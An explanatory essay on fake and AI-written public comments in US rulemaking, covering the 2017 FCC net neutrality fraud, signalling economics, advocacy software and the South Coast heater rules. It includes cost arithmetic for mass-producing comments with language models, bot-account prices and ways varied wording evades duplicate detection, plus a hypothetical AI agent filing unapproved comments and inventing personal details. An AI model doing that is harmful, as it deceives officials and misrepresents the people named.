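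If the group entered 100,000, it added 60,000 people who had not agreed to the message. It could have done this in good faith, because the form asked how many people or entities the comments represented, and an association can reasonably say that it represents all its members. Joining a group may give its board permission to speak for members, but it doesn't show that each member supports every letter, so the group would have multiplied voices without lying. The form also didn't specify whether a trade association with 12 member companies should count the 12 companies or their 80,000 employees.

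The group that entered 40,000 was also doing roughly what ACUS had recommended. ACUS suggested that agencies welcome one comment with many signatures instead of thousands of identical comments, and that published totals include the duplicates an agency leaves out of its docket. The mistake was adding signatures to a total that readers took as a count of comments. GAO had already found in 2020 that the site's totals were sometimes wrong, and left them out of its report.

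Legitimate organisations may seldom have abused the field. In a reply below Haddad and Marcum's post, a researcher who linked to Judge-Lord's work reported checking every attachment from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 comments. The researcher found inflated numbers only from submitters who were not legitimate organisations, and suggested that groups with reputations to protect don't want an agency to catch them lying. This is reassuring about petitions, but the period checked ended well before the grants proposal.

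The same researcher would have kept bulk uploads but limited them to official organisations, perhaps by asking for a tax number. The General Services Administration instead removed the question, and on September 10 it relabelled the total as the number of submissions received, including unpublished ones. The new total is harder to inflate with a single entry, but it is a poorer measure of how many people took part, because a petition with 100,000 signatures now counts as one submission. A group that wants a large total has to get its supporters to submit comments individually, and the researcher expects this to make commenting harder and dockets messier.

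The number of posted comments also doesn't show how many people commented. The Environmental Protection Agency's 2026 proposal on which waters federal law protects had 121,798 comments received but only 2,095 posted. Much of the gap probably comes from 47 records that each represent a whole letter-writing campaign. Posted comments can also be removed. *Comments on OMB research rule mysteriously removed from federal website* reports that this happened to some comments on the grants proposal.

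### An AI agent with a standing instruction

Suppose a retired engineer tells an AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks without supervision, to comment on every federal rule that affects her. Over a year it files 60 comments under her real name, one per docket, so she counts once in each docket.

Whether she agreed to the messages depends on what she told the agent to do. If she told it to oppose anything that raises the price of diesel, she chose the position and left the agent to find the proposals it applies to, much as she might with a human assistant. If she told it to say whatever she would want said, it has to predict her opinion of rules she has never heard of, and she may not have one. Even if the agent always guesses correctly, it is acting for her as the woman who signed for her husband acted for him.

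People join associations so that they don't have to read the Federal Register, and the agent spares the engineer the same work. The difference is that an association comments under its own name, so an official can see that it is one organisation. The engineer's comments look as though she noticed 60 proposals and cared enough to write about each.

The law does not clearly settle the matter. The Administrative Procedure Act invites comments from "interested persons". *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), the ACUS report behind the recommendation, warns that computer-generated comments may raise legal issues under that phrase. The engineer qualifies for any rule that affects her if "interested" means having a stake, but she may not if it means having taken an interest.

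The agent could avoid most of these problems by showing her each draft and waiting for her approval. Her comments would then pass all four tests, though she would probably send fewer than 60. Without that step, a comment passes only if her instruction had already settled what it would say and she still believes it.

### A different letter for every supporter

Suppose an environmental group asks its supporters to oppose a pipeline rule, and 10,000 agree. The group's software writes a different letter for each supporter, who reads and approves it before it goes out. The letters pass all four tests, and an official who counts 10,000 opponents is right.

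Varying the letters can still hide the campaign behind them. Identical letters are a sign of a campaign, and agencies can group them automatically. Revesz describes a tool that reduced 300,000 comments on one proposal to 30,000 distinct ones. Varied letters may defeat such tools and make it look as though 10,000 people each thought of their own argument. If the group wants to give that impression, it is astroturfing, even though it has not multiplied any voices. In 2023, the White House rules office was already considering whether chatbots would fuel mass campaigns, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Spamming democracy* (2023).

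The group may have a more innocent motive for varying the letters. Its supporters want their letters read, and they may suspect that staff skim anything familiar. The group could give supporters varied letters and still disclose the campaign by putting its name at the bottom of each one.

The letters become much more troubling if the software invents facts. A program told to make each letter sound personal might give one supporter an asthmatic daughter and another twenty years' experience as a pipeline welder. ACUS warns that false attribution can mislead an agency, especially when a commenter claims first-hand knowledge, and invented experience can do the same. Supporters who ticked a box without seeing their letters did not agree to those claims, so their letters fail the second test. The agency might still count the opponents correctly, but it could change the rule because of an invented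 welder's warning.

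## The argument that cheap voices make the count misleading

The case against tools that multiply voices concerns the count more than any single letter. It has four premises:

1. Officials and citizens infer what the public thinks partly from the number of voices.
2. The number informs them because each voice comes from one person and costs that person some effort.
3. Cheap tools let one person or organisation add voices that look just like the others.
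4. The people who count cannot tell the added voices from the rest at a cost they can afford.

If all four hold, officials and citizens learn less from the count, and people who use the tools gain influence they have not earned, which is unfair to everyone who wrote honestly.

Legislators have long treated the effort of writing a letter as a strong sign of how much an issue matters to the writer. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University argue in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that language models weaken this sign by making credible text trivial to produce. In their experiment, state legislators answered machine-written emails almost as often as human-written ones.

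In *'Grassroots' Bot Campaigns Are Coming*, Schneier and Farrell (2021) feared that fake comments would drown out real ones and eventually discredit public comment altogether. Firms that sell fake support would then have no public to impersonate, but lobbyists who can prove who they are would gain even more influence. In *Artificial Personas and Public Discourse*, Schneier (2020) had already argued that fake personas could drown out a debate even if they failed to sway it.

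### What officials learn from effort

The idea that effort carries information comes from economics, particularly Michael Spence's 1973 model of education. Employers can't directly see how able an applicant is. If a degree takes an able student the equivalent of two years' hard work and a less able student five, and the better job it leads to is worth three years' work, only able students will bother to get one. Employers can then rely on the degree as a sign of ability even if the course taught nothing useful. Economists call this a costly signal. It works because people who lack the hidden quality would lose more by faking it than they would gain.

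Letters to officials work in much the same way, except that the writers differ mainly in how much they care. If a letter opposing a bypass takes half an hour to write, only residents willing to spend at least that long on the issue will write one. A councillor who receives 1,000 genuine letters therefore learns that 1,000 people cared enough to spend half an hour writing.

Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, applied this reasoning to protest. In the model, a political leader rationally takes a cue from the size of a movement, even though some extremists join to manipulate the leader, whatever they privately know. The leader can cope with a limited number of extremists. A mayor who knows that about 500 people turn out against every development can ignore the first 500 and learn from the rest. But an extremist who adds only one body to a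 crowd can use cheap automated tools to add any number of voices, and the mayor then no longer knows how many to subtract.

Voters make similar inferences. *Information Aggregation Through Costly Political Action* models voters who decide whether to keep the status quo partly by seeing how many people have publicly acted against it. A false count can therefore mislead voters even if every official ignores it.

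People who have paid for fake comments seem to agree that numbers matter. Fortune (2021) reported that, according to internal documents, the broadband industry's 2017 campaign against net neutrality was meant to give the head of the Federal Communications Commission "volume and intellectual cover" for repealing the rules.

Language models can make a comment weaker evidence of effort even when the count of people stays accurate. If a farmer uses one to write a comment about drainage in five minutes instead of an hour, the agency still counts one person but learns less about how strongly the farmer feels. If someone submits comments from 1,000 invented farmers, the agency misjudges both how many people commented and how strongly they feel.

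Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured what happens when a signal that once took effort becomes easy to produce. They used data from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for small coding jobs. Before language models, employers preferred applicants who had tailored their proposals to the job. A one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring helped an applicant as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. After language models spread, employers would pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the person hired would finish the job.

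Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written proposals revealed nothing. Employers hired the most able fifth of applicants 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. The total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1 percent, so the main effect was on who got the work. Unlike employers, officials may count letters without judging their quality, but losing a signal in politics may also hurt particular groups far more than the average effect suggests.

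A signal can remain informative even when people can buy it. Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, model workers who can pass off AI output as their own. When workers can buy this output but not sell any themselves, employers can still learn how able everyone is. But purchases by less able workers raise the standard, so the most able have to work harder to stand out unless AI is very cheap. Similarly, a genuine campaign might need 50,000 letters where 5,000 used to be enough. The comparison is limited because each worker in the model submits work under one name, while someone who fakes letters can use thousands.

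### How much a flood of letters reveals

Suppose an agency proposes 1,000 rules, and the public strongly opposes 100 of them. Each of those 100 draws a flood of hostile letters, and each of the other 900 has probability *q* of drawing a faked one. If an official sees a flood, how likely is it that the public strongly opposes the rule?

There are 100 real floods and, on average, 900*q* fake ones. The chance that a flood reflects real opposition is therefore 100/(100 + 900*q*), or 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9*q*).

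| Chance that someone fakes a flood (*q*) | Real floods | Fake floods | Chance that a flood reflects real opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 | 18 | 85% |
| 0.11 | 100 | about 100 | about 50% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 450 | 18% |
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 10% |

When *q* is 1, every rule draws a flood, so an official learns nothing from seeing one and still knows only that one rule in ten is unpopular. But floods can stop being useful at much lower values of *q*. An official who withdraws a rule only if strong opposition is more likely than not should stop acting on floods once *q* exceeds one in nine.

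Officials have to guess *q*, and a wrong guess also does damage. If the true figure is 0.02 but news stories about bots lead an official to assume 0.5, the official will dismiss floods that are mostly genuine.

In this example, the absence of a flood means that the public does not strongly oppose the rule, whatever the value of *q*. In *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (Lohmann 1995), policymakers similarly learn from people who abstain as well as from those who act. In practice, silence is weaker evidence, because most people never hear about most proposed rules.

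In the same example, the unfairness is greatest when fakes are rare, because each faker then gains the most unearned weight, while the loss of information is greatest when fakes are common. When *q* is 0.02, a flood is a fairly reliable sign of strong opposition, so a fake one raises the official's estimate of strong opposition from 10 percent to 85 percent. When *q* is 0.5, a fake flood raises it only to 18 percent.

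According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), agencies already receive more comments on major rules than they can meaningfully handle, so they prioritize sophisticated parties whose objections threaten a lawsuit. If fake comments make ordinary people's comments less credible, companies with lawyers may gain unfair influence without faking anything, much as Schneier and Farrell expected.

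### What a fake voice costs

The value of *q* depends partly on price. A company that stands to lose $50,000 from a rule won't spend $100,000 on a flood of fake letters, but it might spend $5,000. The money has to cover the text, the identities of the supposed senders, and delivery.

Text now costs almost nothing. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists its cheapest current model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at 10 cents per million tokens of input and 50 cents per million tokens of output. A token is a piece of text about four characters long on average, so a 200-word comment has about 300. With a 500-token prompt that describes the rule and the position to take, the calculation is:

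- output: 300 × $0.50 / 1,000,000 = $0.00015
- input: 500 × $0.10 / 1,000,000 = $0.00005
- total: $0.0002

A million comments therefore cost $200. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Luna. With Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5.2, a million comments of the same length cost $16,000. Prices are falling quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was cutting the price of Luna's previous version by about 80 percent. Even after that cut, the older version cost more than twice as much per comment as GPT-6 Luna.

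Text was already cheap for anyone willing to repeat it. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that the broadband campaign paid $4.2 million for 8.5 million fake comments. That is about 49 cents each, and little of it can have paid for writing, since many of the comments were identical. Schneier and Farrell describe others as patchworks that swapped "Federal Communications Commission" for "FCC" and made similar substitutions.

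Writing a different comment each time used to be expensive. If people on the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour had spent ten minutes writing each of the 8.5 million comments, their wages alone would have cost more than $10 million. Claude Haiku 5.5 could write them for about $1,700. Language models therefore let campaigns avoid the repeated wording that exposed earlier ones, which matters more than the money saved on text.

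Language models do much less to make identities easier to obtain. On a US docket that accepts any name, anyone can invent a person with or without a language model. Legislators' offices ask for an address in the district, so a faker needs a list of real residents or at least plausible addresses. The companies behind the fake net neutrality comments took names and email addresses from old files and hacked data.

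Fake social media accounts cost money because platforms usually send a code to a phone number before they open an account. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what vendors charge to get past this check. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo ID rules. At the US price, 10,000 accounts cost $2,600, while one comment from each account costs $2 in total. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large provider and over 90 percent with another. The better services use physical SIM cards, which language models do not make cheaper.

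How easily a group can deliver mass comments depends on the channel. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay published soon after ChatGPT's release, explains that organisations submitting comments to regulations.gov in bulk needed a key that the government could revoke, and could send at most 500 comments an hour. Submitting a million comments with one key would have taken 83 days of continuous sending, longer than most comment periods. The government disabled the bulk tool for advocacy groups in 2025, so they now have to use the web form and its CAPTCHA.

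AI agents that can operate a browser may lower this cost, although they would still have to get past the puzzle. They also use far more computing than writing the comment does. Anthropic's browser tool adds about 6,600 tokens to a request, roughly eight times as many as the comment and its prompt combined, and filling in a form takes several requests.

Senders still leave traces, such as thousands of submissions from one network address or in one hour, but an official who sees only the letters can't use them. *Robotic rulemaking* warns of a "pooling equilibrium", in which genuine and fake comments look so alike that agencies have to treat them the same and may discount them all. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that may be AI-generated.

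Contacting the apparent senders is more accurate than checking their letters for signs of AI, because honest people use AI too, but it takes time. At five minutes a call, phoning 10,000 people would take one employee more than 800 hours. The official may not need to sort every letter, however. Calling a random 200 senders would take about 17 hours and would be enough to estimate the share of genuine letters to within about seven percentage points. For legislators, whose forms ask for phone numbers, the fourth premise is therefore weaker than it looks. Sampling helps agencies less, because most of their comments come without contact details. In both cases, it works only if people answer and tell the truth.

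### Free time, rival campaigns and sceptical officials

Effort also reflects free time, so the second premise overstates what officials could learn from letters even before AI. A nurse on night shifts may care more about a rule than a retired neighbour who writes three letters about it. If a language model cuts the work from an hour to five minutes, the nurse may write too, and the letters will give a fairer picture of who cares. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* goes further, arguing that representatives now get only coarse signals from the public and that AI could help people communicate much more. This is a good reply to the worry about lost effort, but it doesn't address letters sent in the names of invented people.

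Rival campaigns may cancel each other out, but the official still loses information. If 60,000 real people oppose a rule and 40,000 support it, and each side adds 500,000 fake letters, the opponents still lead by 20,000, but the split shrinks from 60–40 to about 51–49. A small difference in spending can then change which side appears to be ahead. If the supporters send 530,000 fakes instead, they appear to lead by 10,000.

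The two sides are unlikely to match each other so closely, because they differ in money and in willingness to deceive. Even when the numbers are similar, officials may learn little from them. In the net neutrality case, Kreps and Kriner compare more than 8 million comments from the industry campaign with about 7 million from one student on the other side. These similar totals don't show how many people held either view.

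Officials can also adjust by no longer trusting floods. A faker pays for a flood because someone may believe it, so if officials stop trusting floods, faking them is no longer worthwhile. That should keep *q* below 1 as long as fake voices still cost something. But officials who stop trusting floods also ignore real ones, and if they start trusting floods again, faking them becomes worthwhile again.

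Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite a partial solution from the economists Frankel and Kartik. A decision-maker does better by committing in advance to give manipulable data less weight than it seems to deserve, because people then have less reason to manipulate it. They also cite a study of how employers adapted after an AI writing tool became available on a job site. The link between the quality of a cover letter and the chance of a callback weakened by half, and employers gave more weight to work histories.

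Political offices have fewer alternatives. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* proposes that five to ten volunteer offices in the House test software that looks for positions supported by people who otherwise disagree. Ten thousand copies of one opinion would then count for little, although someone could still invent supporters on both sides. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on district polls and town meetings. These may work for a farm bill that most of the district has heard of, but they are less useful to an agency that wants to know what people think of a maintenance order for one model of Airbus.

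## The fake comments on net neutrality

The best-documented case of faked public support dates from 2017, before language models could write a passable letter. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging for faster delivery. To do this, the FCC placed the providers under Title II of the Communications Act, which covers telephone companies. Ajit Pai, the FCC chairman under President Trump, proposed to undo the change, and the FCC received more than 22 million comments between late April and the end of August 2017.

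New York's attorney general, Letitia James, published the fullest investigation, *Fake Comments*, in May 2021. Her office concluded that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, 2021).

| Who sent them | Position | Fake comments | Names used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms working for the broadband industry | For repeal | more than 8.5 million | Real people's, without consent |
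| A 19-year-old student in California | Against repeal | more than 7.7 million | Invented |
| Unknown | Against repeal | more than 1.6 million | Fictitious, many with foreign addresses |

Fake comments against repeal therefore slightly outnumbered fake comments for it. Gizmodo's *Telecoms Paid Henchmen to Flood FCC* attributes all 9.3 million comments on that side to the student, but James' office did not establish who sent the last 1.6 million. The industry's comments failed one of the four tests for an ordinary voice, the one on consent, while the student's failed all four. That leaves about 4 million comments that the office did not count as fake.

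### The industry's recruiting firms

The industry ran its campaign through Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members include AT&T, Comcast and the main trade groups. Senior executives oversaw the work and a Washington lobbying firm managed it from day to day, according to Inside Towers' *NY AG Fines Companies That Spammed FCC With Fake Comments*. They wanted numbers that Pai could cite. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* quotes an email in which one executive, a former FCC chairman, wrote that Pai should be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position".

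1. The campaign hired lead generators, which are companies that collect people's contact details and sell them to marketers. It hired some of them through intermediaries.
2. Nearly 80 percent of the comments were to come from "co-registration". A website offers visitors a reward for their details, and a request to join the campaign appears next to the offer. The rewards ranged from discounted children's films to free trials of male enhancement products.
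3. Advertisements elsewhere on the web were to bring in the other 20 percent.
4. The firms would pass on the details of everyone who agreed, and the campaign would file a comment in each person's name.

Most of the firms never showed anyone the request. Threatpost quotes the finding that they took names and addresses they had bought or collected months or years earlier and passed them off as those of people who had agreed to join. Fluent, the largest supplier, "never asked a single person for their consent". The campaign also sent Congress more than half a million fake letters, including 360,000 supplied by Fluent.

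BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* traced one branch of the operation in 2019. Broadband for America hired the political strategist Ralph Reed, Reed hired a consultancy called Media Bridge, and Media Bridge hired LCX Digital, a small advertising agency in California, to find the commenters. LCX supplied about 1.5 million names, most of which matched a database that hackers had stolen and posted online in 2016.

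Reed's lawyer told BuzzFeed News that the vendors had promised to check all names and addresses against public databases. Such a check could not have caught this fraud, because most of the names and addresses were real.

Some comments supporting repeal were filed in the names of dead people. One used the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau County, New York, who had died seven years earlier. Sarah Reeves of Eugene, Oregon, found a comment in the name of her mother, who had died more than a year before it appeared. She also found one in her own name opposing net neutrality, which she strongly supported. She and her sister looked for a way to remove their mother's comment, but the FCC did not offer one.

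### The student's script

The computer science student worked alone and used much simpler methods. Software gave each comment a made-up name and address, probably from FakeNameGenerator.com, according to MediaPost's *Broadband Industry Financed Phony Comments Against Net Neutrality*. It then added a disposable email address and submitted the comments one by one. Spread evenly over the whole comment period, 7.7 million comments come to about 42 a minute. The FCC had no safeguard to detect or stop so many submissions from a single source.

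One person with a script submitted almost as many fake comments as an industry campaign that hired a chain of contractors, and neither operation needed a language model. Both deceived anyone who counted the comments, but the industry's firms also wronged the people whose names they used.

### Money and penalties

Reports put the industry's spending at either $4.2 million, the cost of generating the comments, or $8.2 million, the total for the campaign. Inside Towers gives the total as "more than $8 million". The industry's plan also included press outreach, social media campaigns and filings by free-market economists, which probably account for much of the difference.

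The earlier figure of about 49 cents per comment is based on the smaller sum. Using the whole $8.2 million gives 96 cents, but that total also paid for press work. Either way, each apparent supporter cost less than a dollar. Media Bridge quoted about the same price on its website, telling prospective clients that a million dollars would most likely get them more than a million people.

James' office settled with three firms in 2021 and three more in 2023. Insurance Journal (2023) gives the comment counts and the later payments.

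| Firm | Settled | Fake comments supplied | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 2021 | about 4.8 million | $3.7 million |
| React2Media | 2021 | about 329,000 | $550,000 |
| Opt-Intelligence | 2021 | more than 250,000 | $150,000 |
| LCX | 2023 | 1.5 million | $500,000 |
| Lead ID | 2023 | 1.5 million | $30,000 |
| Ifficient | 2023 | more than 840,000 | $85,000 |

The counts add up to more than 8.5 million, probably because Ifficient and Opt-Intelligence passed on other firms' work. The payments include $100,000 from LCX to the San Diego district attorney and $21,250 from Ifficient to Colorado.

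Together the firms paid about $5 million, somewhat more than the industry had spent on the comments. That total may overstate the deterrent, because the settlements also covered other campaigns and the amounts varied widely. Lead ID fabricated another half a million responses in campaigns between 2017 and 2019, so it paid at most 1.5 cents for each fabricated response. A firm that expected so small a penalty would still profit if it charged a fraction of 49 cents a comment. Fluent, which paid far more, told Shepardson (2021) that its settlement covered "legacy practices" from before late 2018 and would have little impact on how it served clients.

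The broadband companies paid no penalty. James' office found no evidence that they or their lobbying firm had direct knowledge of the fraud, so it did not find that they had broken New York law. It did find that the organisers had ignored red flags, including complaints from people whose names the campaign had used. Washington Examiner's *Broadband companies paid for millions of fake anti-net neutrality comments* quotes a narrower finding, that there was no evidence of such knowledge "at the inception of the campaign", which leaves open what the organisers suspected once the complaints came in. Knowledge would have been hard to prove anyway, because each client in the chain of contractors could point to assurances from the next firm down.

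### How the fakes came to light

By mid-May 2017, someone had submitted the same comment opposing the net neutrality rules 440,000 times, as Pressman (2017) reported in *Turns Out Almost All Non-Spam Net Neutrality Comments Support Rules*. When journalists contacted people whose names were on such comments, several said they had not written them.

In November, the Pew Research Center published *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* (Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor, 2017), an analysis of all 21.7 million comments submitted online. It found that only 6 percent of the comments were unique. The seven most common texts made up 38 percent of the total, and six of the seven opposed the rules. About 57 percent of comments had either a disposable email address or one that appeared on at least one other comment. The FCC was supposed to verify email addresses, but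 had definitely done so for only 3 percent of comments. Nearly 17,000 comments gave the author's name as "Net Neutrality".

These findings do not measure fraud, though many people read them that way. The most common text, with 2.8 million copies, was a form letter from battleforthenet.com in favour of the rules. Almost all of the 475,482 comments that arrived in a single second on July 19 were versions of that letter. A group that collects signatures for weeks and then uploads them in one batch would produce this pattern. The campaign group Fight for the Future (2017) complained that the Pew study had conflated "legitimate grassroots advocacy" with fraud. Hitlin and colleagues had written that there was nothing inherently wrong with filing comments in bulk, but this got less attention than the 6 percent figure.

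Duplicate text reveals a campaign, but other evidence is needed to show whether the people in it are real. A search for duplicates can also miss a campaign that varies its wording. The data scientist Jeff Kao found 1.3 million comments made from one template by software that swapped phrases so that each looked like an individual's opinion. Some were ungrammatical, with phrases such as "a exploitation of the open Internet". Hitlin and colleagues found 86,237 comments that arrived in one second, with no two exactly alike.

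Other investigators emailed the supposed commenters. Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies* (2017) reports that nearly all of the support for Pai's plan was fake and nearly all of the support for the existing rules was real. The second finding is unreliable, because a real person whose name was used without permission can reply and deny the comment, but an invented person can't. The method was therefore good at exposing the industry's fakes, which used real people's names, but almost useless for detecting the student's, which used invented ones.

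BuzzFeed News traced fake comments to particular firms through the file-sharing service that the FCC had let organisations use for bulk uploads. The service recorded who sent each file. Media Bridge had uploaded one group of 1.9 million comments, and 94 percent of the email addresses in it appeared in the stolen database. Media Bridge replied that a high match rate was a sign of validity, since most Americans' details have leaked somewhere. But no other major uploader had a match rate above 50 percent. Media Bridge's comments also repeated oddities from the database, including a street address with underscores in place of spaces.

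Most of the remaining 6 percent had a different origin. About 100,000 people had apparently commented in 2016 on a rule about cable television boxes, and a year later 99.9 percent of their names and addresses appeared in the net neutrality docket. No honest campaign could reach almost all of them again and persuade them to comment on a different subject.

The FCC refused to give BuzzFeed News its server logs, and New York's attorney general said in 2017 that the agency had given "no substantive response" to requests for information. When The New York Times sued for similar records, the FCC argued that releasing the internet addresses behind the comments would invade people's privacy. A federal judge ruled for the newspaper in 2020 (Common Dreams, 2020), writing that if fraud drowns out genuine comments, "the notice-and-comment process has failed" (quoted by the First Amendment Coalition).

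Schneier on Security (2021) says the scheme was discovered because it was "relatively crude". A language model would have avoided the repeated texts and the clumsy template, but it would not have hidden the evidence against Media Bridge and LCX, which consisted of the match with the stolen database, the upload records and the recycled list of names. Still, repeated wording first made people suspicious. If all 8.5 million comments had read differently, journalists might never have checked where the names came from.

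### What genuine commenters wanted

Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, estimated that about 800,000 of the comments were real and unique. Of these, 99.7 percent favoured net neutrality, according to PC Gamer's *Almost everyone who sent the FCC a unique comment last year favored net neutrality*. Kao separately reached the same percentage. The Pew figure of 6 percent implies more unique comments, about 1.3 million, perhaps because Hitlin and colleagues grouped only nearly identical texts. If a supporter added a sentence or two to a short form letter, that comment could count as unique.

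The 99.7 percent figure is good evidence about people who wrote their own comments, but it is far too high as a measure of public opinion. The comedian John Oliver had urged viewers of his programme to defend the rules, and more than 2.1 million comments arrived in the next five days. Counting only unique comments also leaves out everyone who signed a form letter. Three popular texts against the rules matched wording on the website of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance. Together they appeared in almost 2.4 million comments, some of which may well have come from people who agreed with the wording.

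Broadband for America commissioned its own study, which reached the opposite result. *Bots Lose, Real Americans Win With the Internet Policy Debate*, an opinion piece in Morning Consult, quotes the study's conclusion that 69.9 percent of comments favoured repeal after allowing for fake and unverifiable foreign ones. A possible explanation lies in the attorney general's figures. Removing the 9.3 million fakes that opposed repeal from the total of 22 million leaves 12.7 million comments, and the industry's 8.5 million fakes make up 67 percent of those. A filter that removed comments from invented people and foreign addresses but kept comments under real names would therefore have shown a large majority for repeal, even if no genuine commenter had wanted it.

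### Whether the fakes changed the outcome

The fake comments probably did not change the outcome. Party control of the FCC, rather than comment totals, explains its votes both to adopt the rules and to repeal them. The commission split 3–2 along party lines each time, adopting the rules in 2015 under a Democratic majority and repealing them on December 14, 2017, under a Republican one. Before the 2015 vote, the conservative group American Commitment had gathered nearly 800,000 submissions against the rules, some of them also suspect, and had claimed a "landslide", but the commission adopted the rules anyway.

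Before the vote, the FCC's general counsel told New York's attorney general that the agency did not make policy "merely by tallying the comments on either side". The FCC later wrote that the order "did not rely on or cite" comments that only declared support or opposition under multiple names. It invited people who complained of impersonation to file a statement saying so. On December 4, members of Congress asked Pai to postpone the vote until the agency had reviewed the record. He answered on January 11, four weeks after the vote, according to the Benton Institute.

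In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld most of the order, including the decision to take broadband out of Title II. Cosgrove explains that the court sent three issues back to the agency and struck down the part that barred states from making their own rules. In *Implications of Mozilla for Agency Economic Analysis*, Ellig counts 27 pages of the 146-page opinion on whether the FCC's economic analysis was sound.

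The industry may never have expected the comments to change any votes. Its executives wanted "cover", which is useful to an official who has already decided and needs to appear to have public support. The comments may not have provided much, since reports of fakes began within weeks and the repeal became known partly for its fraudulent comments. If, as the FCC said in its defence, it gave no weight to the number of fake comments, it presumably also gave none to the number of real people who signed form letters for honest campaigns.

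## Advocacy software and comments people deny sending

The broadband industry's 2017 campaign relied on a chain of contractors to find names, write comments and file them. Advocacy software does all three jobs in one product. CiviClick, a vendor, counts large companies, nonprofits, trade associations and lobbying firms among its users, and campaigns on opposite sides of an issue often use similar tools. In 2025 and 2026, people in several US states denied sending messages that officials had received in their names. Headlines about these cases tend to conflate three questions on which the evidence is quite different: whether the named senders consented, whether AI wrote the messages, and whether the messages changed a decision.

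### From a contact list to an official's inbox

A typical campaign works as follows.

1. The client contacts its own members or pays the vendor to find new supporters. CiviClick (2025) advertises a database of more than 50 million "opt-in" contacts, and it tags them by the policy issues that interest them.
2. The vendor sends these people emails, texts or advertisements that link to a form. The client may pay a fixed price for each person who completes it, which the industry calls a conversion.
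3. The supporter opens the form, which may already contain their details. OneClickPolitics' *Comprehensive digital advocacy solutions* advertises that prefilled forms raise conversion rates by over 20 percent.
4. The software drafts the message. Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's founder, explains in Campaigns & Elections' *Picking the Right Platform for Your Digital Advocacy Efforts* that its AI starts from the client's default message or document and adjusts the content to each lawmaker's party. It can also build in a few details from the supporter, because, as CiviClick tells customers, officials find it easy to discount thousands of identical messages.
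5. The software delivers the messages. CiviClick lets clients spread them out to create "a steady drumbeat of support", while OneClickPolitics can hold them and deliver them all at once.

Consent can fail at several of these steps. Someone who opted in to news about energy prices agreed only to receive messages. A prefilled form needs only a click or two, so a person may approve a letter without reading it and honestly deny it three months later. Someone else in the household could click the link and send a letter under the name already on the form. If the software writes the letter after the click, the supporter has not agreed to its words unless the vendor shows them the final text. Quorum's *AI-powered personalization is the new standard in grassroots advocacy* describes AI rewriting as optional and lets supporters write their own messages.

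Paying for each conversion is cheaper for the client than paying for advertisements that nobody answers, but it rewards the vendor for counting doubtful cases. CiviClick guarantees a number of conversions if it can build an audience 40 to 50 times as large, so it expects 2 to 2.5 percent of that audience to respond. If fewer do, the vendor has to find more people or miss its target. The firms that supplied names in 2017 also had targets to meet, and most met them without asking the people whose names they used.

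### The South Coast heater rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 it proposed two rules to shift sales of home furnaces and water heaters from gas to electric heat pumps. The rules aimed for heat pumps to reach 30 percent of sales by 2027 and 90 percent by 2036. Manufacturers could have kept selling gas appliances, but they would have paid fees of $50 to $500 on them and probably passed the fees on to buyers. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma.

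Its board rejected the rules 7–5 on June 6, 2025, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, which public affairs consultant Matt Klink had hired. Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the owner of the Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas), which opposed the rules. He did not tell the newspaper who paid for the campaign.

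Klink and Clevinger had already described their work in *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored article in Campaigns & Elections. Clevinger said CiviClick had contacted more than half a million people from its database. The district amended the rules halfway through, so the campaign had to ask people to write again. The second round produced three times as many emails as the first.

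These figures are plausible by CiviClick's own standards. If both rounds went to all half a million people, 20,000 emails is an average response rate of 2 percent per round, at the bottom of the range the company expects. But anyone who wrote in both rounds is counted twice. With about 5,000 emails in the first round and 15,000 in the second, the total could have come from as few as 15,000 people, even if all of them agreed to send the emails.

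Some who agreed may also have opposed a stricter measure than the one the board was voting on. Klink told Campaigns & Elections that consumers would have been unable to buy a gas replacement or would have paid taxes to do so. Officials said people could still have bought gas appliances.

The campaign's size is hard to judge from the public record. A page on South Coast AQMD's website lists batches of comment letters from various senders, totalling 856 in opposition and 24 in support. It also has letters from cities, heater manufacturers, SoCalGas and environmental coalitions. The rules' supporters had organised too. The climate group 350.org had a form on its website, *Tell SCAQMD*, with a prewritten letter that they could edit.

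### What five replies can show

District staff became suspicious and contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that only five answered. Two confirmed sending a letter, and three said they knew nothing about it.

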